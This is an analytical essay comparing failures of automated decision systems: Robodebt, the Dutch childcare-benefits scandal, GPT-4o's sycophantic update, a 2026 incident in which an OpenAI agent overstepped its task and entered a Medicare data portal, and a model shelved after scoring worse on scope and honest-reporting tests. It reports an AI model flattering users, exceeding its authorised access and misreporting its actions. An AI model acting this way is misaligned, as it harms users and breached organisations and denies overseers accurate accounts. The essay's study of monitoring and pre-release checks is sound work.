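Officials had a warning from the pilot before the launch. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the commission's point that if 60% of people didn't respond, the scheme would raise probably inaccurate debts against 60% of those it contacted. Frontline staff also warned officials that data matching would produce incorrect debts.

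Some people actively defeated the checks. Australia's anti-corruption commission, NACC (2026), found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled the Ombudsman, and the other had misled officials who were preparing the cabinet submission, according to Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). An impact assessment would have been little use to managers who already knew the bad news and didn't want to hear it. Calling all the harm after early 2017 "unintended" also stretches the term, because newspapers were by then reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and ministers still defended the scheme.

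The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It asked the government to consult advocacy groups and frontline staff, publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, give people a clear way to seek review, and consider setting up a body to audit such systems. These recommendations are sensible and come from a thorough inquiry, but they are expert opinion, since the commission had no comparable scheme with these protections to examine. The case for publishing tribunal decisions is among the strongest, because the tribunal's first-level rulings were unpublished, which made it easier for the department to settle each case and continue the scheme.

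Robodebt followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so it provides no evidence about choosing training data or testing how a model performs for different groups. It is more relevant to measures that apply to any automated decision, such as piloting, consultation and human review.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

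The debts were so large because officials and judges read the law to mean that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their own share of the childcare costs should lose the whole benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't account for a €200 contribution could owe the full €10,000. The inquiry blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and the tax authority.

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to help decide which applicants to check. The model learned from past cases and took into account whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the high-risk applications, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that they received no explanation of the scores, which left them little information to work from.

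Fixing only the model would have left the larger part of the problem. Removing nationality from the model would have made the checks fairer without reducing the damage to parents who failed them. A proportionate rule would have greatly reduced the harm from each mistake, but parents without Dutch nationality would still have faced more checks. Officials also treated people unfairly without an algorithm, stopping payments to hundreds of parents because those parents used a childcare agency under suspicion.

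### An over-agreeable chatbot

OpenAI's failure in April 2025 was much shorter, and the company's account describes the decision in unusual detail. An update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT made it "sycophantic", or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

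OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. A thumbs up is a proxy for helpfulness, but people sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them.

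Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that the company's written rules for its models had a section against sycophancy. But OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so the company had no way to tell whether the model followed that section.

The other tests mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite this concern and later called the decision "the wrong call".

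A small trial is also unlikely to detect rare harms. Suppose the update would lead one user in 100,000 to make a dangerous decision. A trial with 10,000 users would have a 90% chance of missing the problem. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, and a release to that many people would lead to about 5,000 dangerous decisions.

Monitoring after release worked better. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Robodebt's faults were public within about four months of its full launch, yet the government kept using averaging for nearly three more years. The two cases differed mainly in how the organisations responded to complaints. OpenAI had an older version ready and a commercial reason to use it, whereas the Australian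 government was counting on the scheme's savings.

OpenAI's account is fairly credible because the company admits that managers overrode a warning. But OpenAI doesn't say how many people were harmed, and its account can't establish that testers' unease is a reliable warning of harm. The testers were mainly worried about tone and style, and the company doesn't disclose how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they had doubts about half of all updates, stopping whenever a tester was uneasy would block many good ones. OpenAI still promised to block future launches on such evidence, even when its metrics looked good.

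### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a data portal run by the Australian agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked it to research medical spending. It had already failed to get non-public data from another government body, and it retrieved both public and non-public files from the portal. The agent had a legitimate task but went beyond its limits and reached a real organisation, as in the attack that researchers replayed after the UK AI Security Institute's test.

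Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency's public inbox for security tip-offs | 83 |
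| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The agent was an internal one without the safeguards that OpenAI normally puts on its public models. Monitoring was also slow. Nobody stopped the agent at the time, and OpenAI found the breach only through a retrospective review of "billions" of evaluation and training runs.

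*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's complaint about how long OpenAI took to disclose the breach. The dates support the complaint, but the government also lost nine days after OpenAI's email arrived. A rule specifying whom companies must notify could have saved most of those nine days. Requiring notification within three days of discovery could have saved nearly four weeks, and catching the agent immediately could have saved up to 54 days.

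The known harm was limited. OpenAI and the government both say there is no evidence that the agent accessed personal records, according to *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026). The effects may have been wider than first reported, since the government was also looking into three other systems (*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, Hollingworth, 2026).

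In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, OpenAI has since described stronger measures for internal use: monitoring of everything an agent does, including its written reasoning, and an alignment test that can block a model before staff use it. Both address faults in the Medicare case, but the company's description isn't evidence of how often they work.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

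Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The company confirmed this four days after the prime minister criticised it in public. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026.

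Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. A model that fails both is especially risky, because it may exceed its instructions and then hide this from the person who could correct it.

This is the clearest case here of a check that changed a decision before release. In 2025 OpenAI had promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and in 2026 it did so at some commercial cost. But the tests may not have been the only reason, because the Medicare breach had just made this kind of behaviour embarrassing. Outsiders can't tell whether the company would have made the same decision without the breach.

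It is also unclear how much harm the decision averted, because nobody has observed GPT-6.1 Astra in use by ordinary people. Most of the public account comes from OpenAI's head of safety systems, as reported in the *Wall Street Journal*, and the company benefits from looking careful. Cancelling a release doesn't protect people from harm caused by internal use, which is how the Medicare breach happened.

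Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company shouldn't make such decisions alone. The GPT-4o case supports this worry, since OpenAI looked at mixed evidence and chose to launch. An outside body could also make mistakes, as the Ombudsman did over Robodebt, particularly if it depended on the company for information.

### What incident databases count

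Several organisations collect cases like these so that researchers can look for patterns. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, and its editors group articles about the same event. The OECD's monitor draws on news articles and includes machine-written summaries. Both are useful for finding examples, as Saxena and colleagues did when building their grids for spotting unwise projects.

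The OECD's monitor covers hazards as well as incidents, so a researcher who counts its entries could mistake precautions for harms. For example, *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026) reports that a company paused work because a model might be dangerous.

The counts also depend heavily on what journalists cover and what companies disclose. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 serious failures one year, and the press reports 5% of them. The next year there are 600 failures, but after a scandal the press reports 15%. The number of new cases in the database would rise from 50 to 90, an increase of 80%, while the true number of failures fell by 40%.

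Companies that look for failures can appear worse than those that don't. The Medicare breach became public only after OpenAI had searched its own records and told the government. A company that kept no records would have had nothing to disclose. Device recalls have the same weakness as evidence. People harmed without knowing it are also likely to be missing from the databases.

### Hindsight and unreported successes

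A case can establish what caused a harm when the mechanism is simple enough to check. For example, anyone can confirm with arithmetic that averaging income produces false debts for people with irregular earnings. It is much harder to show from a case that a missing measure would have prevented the harm.

Suppose 1,000 projects each have a 5% chance of hurting people, whether or not the team consults outsiders, and 800 of the teams don't. About 50 projects will hurt people, and about 40 of those will come from teams that didn't consult outsiders. That is 80%, the same share as among the harmless projects. An investigator who studied only the 50 harmful projects would miss that comparison and might conclude that the lack of consultation caused the harm.

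Consulting welfare groups might not have stopped Robodebt. Officials failed to consult them, but the main welfare body wrote to the minister in December 2016 to explain the problem with averaging, and the government didn't stop the scheme. Consultation might have worked better earlier, before ministers had defended the scheme in public, but officials had already set aside the lawyers' advice and the results of the pilot. The commission seems to have recognised that officials can ignore what they are told, since it recommended that consultation with staff be "genuine and receptive".

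Successful measures, by contrast, leave little to report. Suppose a test stops 90 of 100 dangerous releases. If all ten that get through make the news, but companies announce only two of the 90 cancellations, the public record will contain 12 cases. The test will have failed in ten of them, or 83%, although it stopped 90% of the dangerous releases. GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare exception because OpenAI had already planned a launch and confirmed the cancellation.

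Aviation has partly dealt with this by collecting reports of near misses. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system where pilots and others can report dangerous events even when nobody was hurt. AI companies could go further, because they often have records of the uneventful cases too. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of runs, so the company may be able to calculate how often its agents exceeded their instructions with and without a particular safeguard. If it had switched the safeguard on for randomly chosen runs, the difference between the two rates would be a fair estimate of the safeguard's effect.
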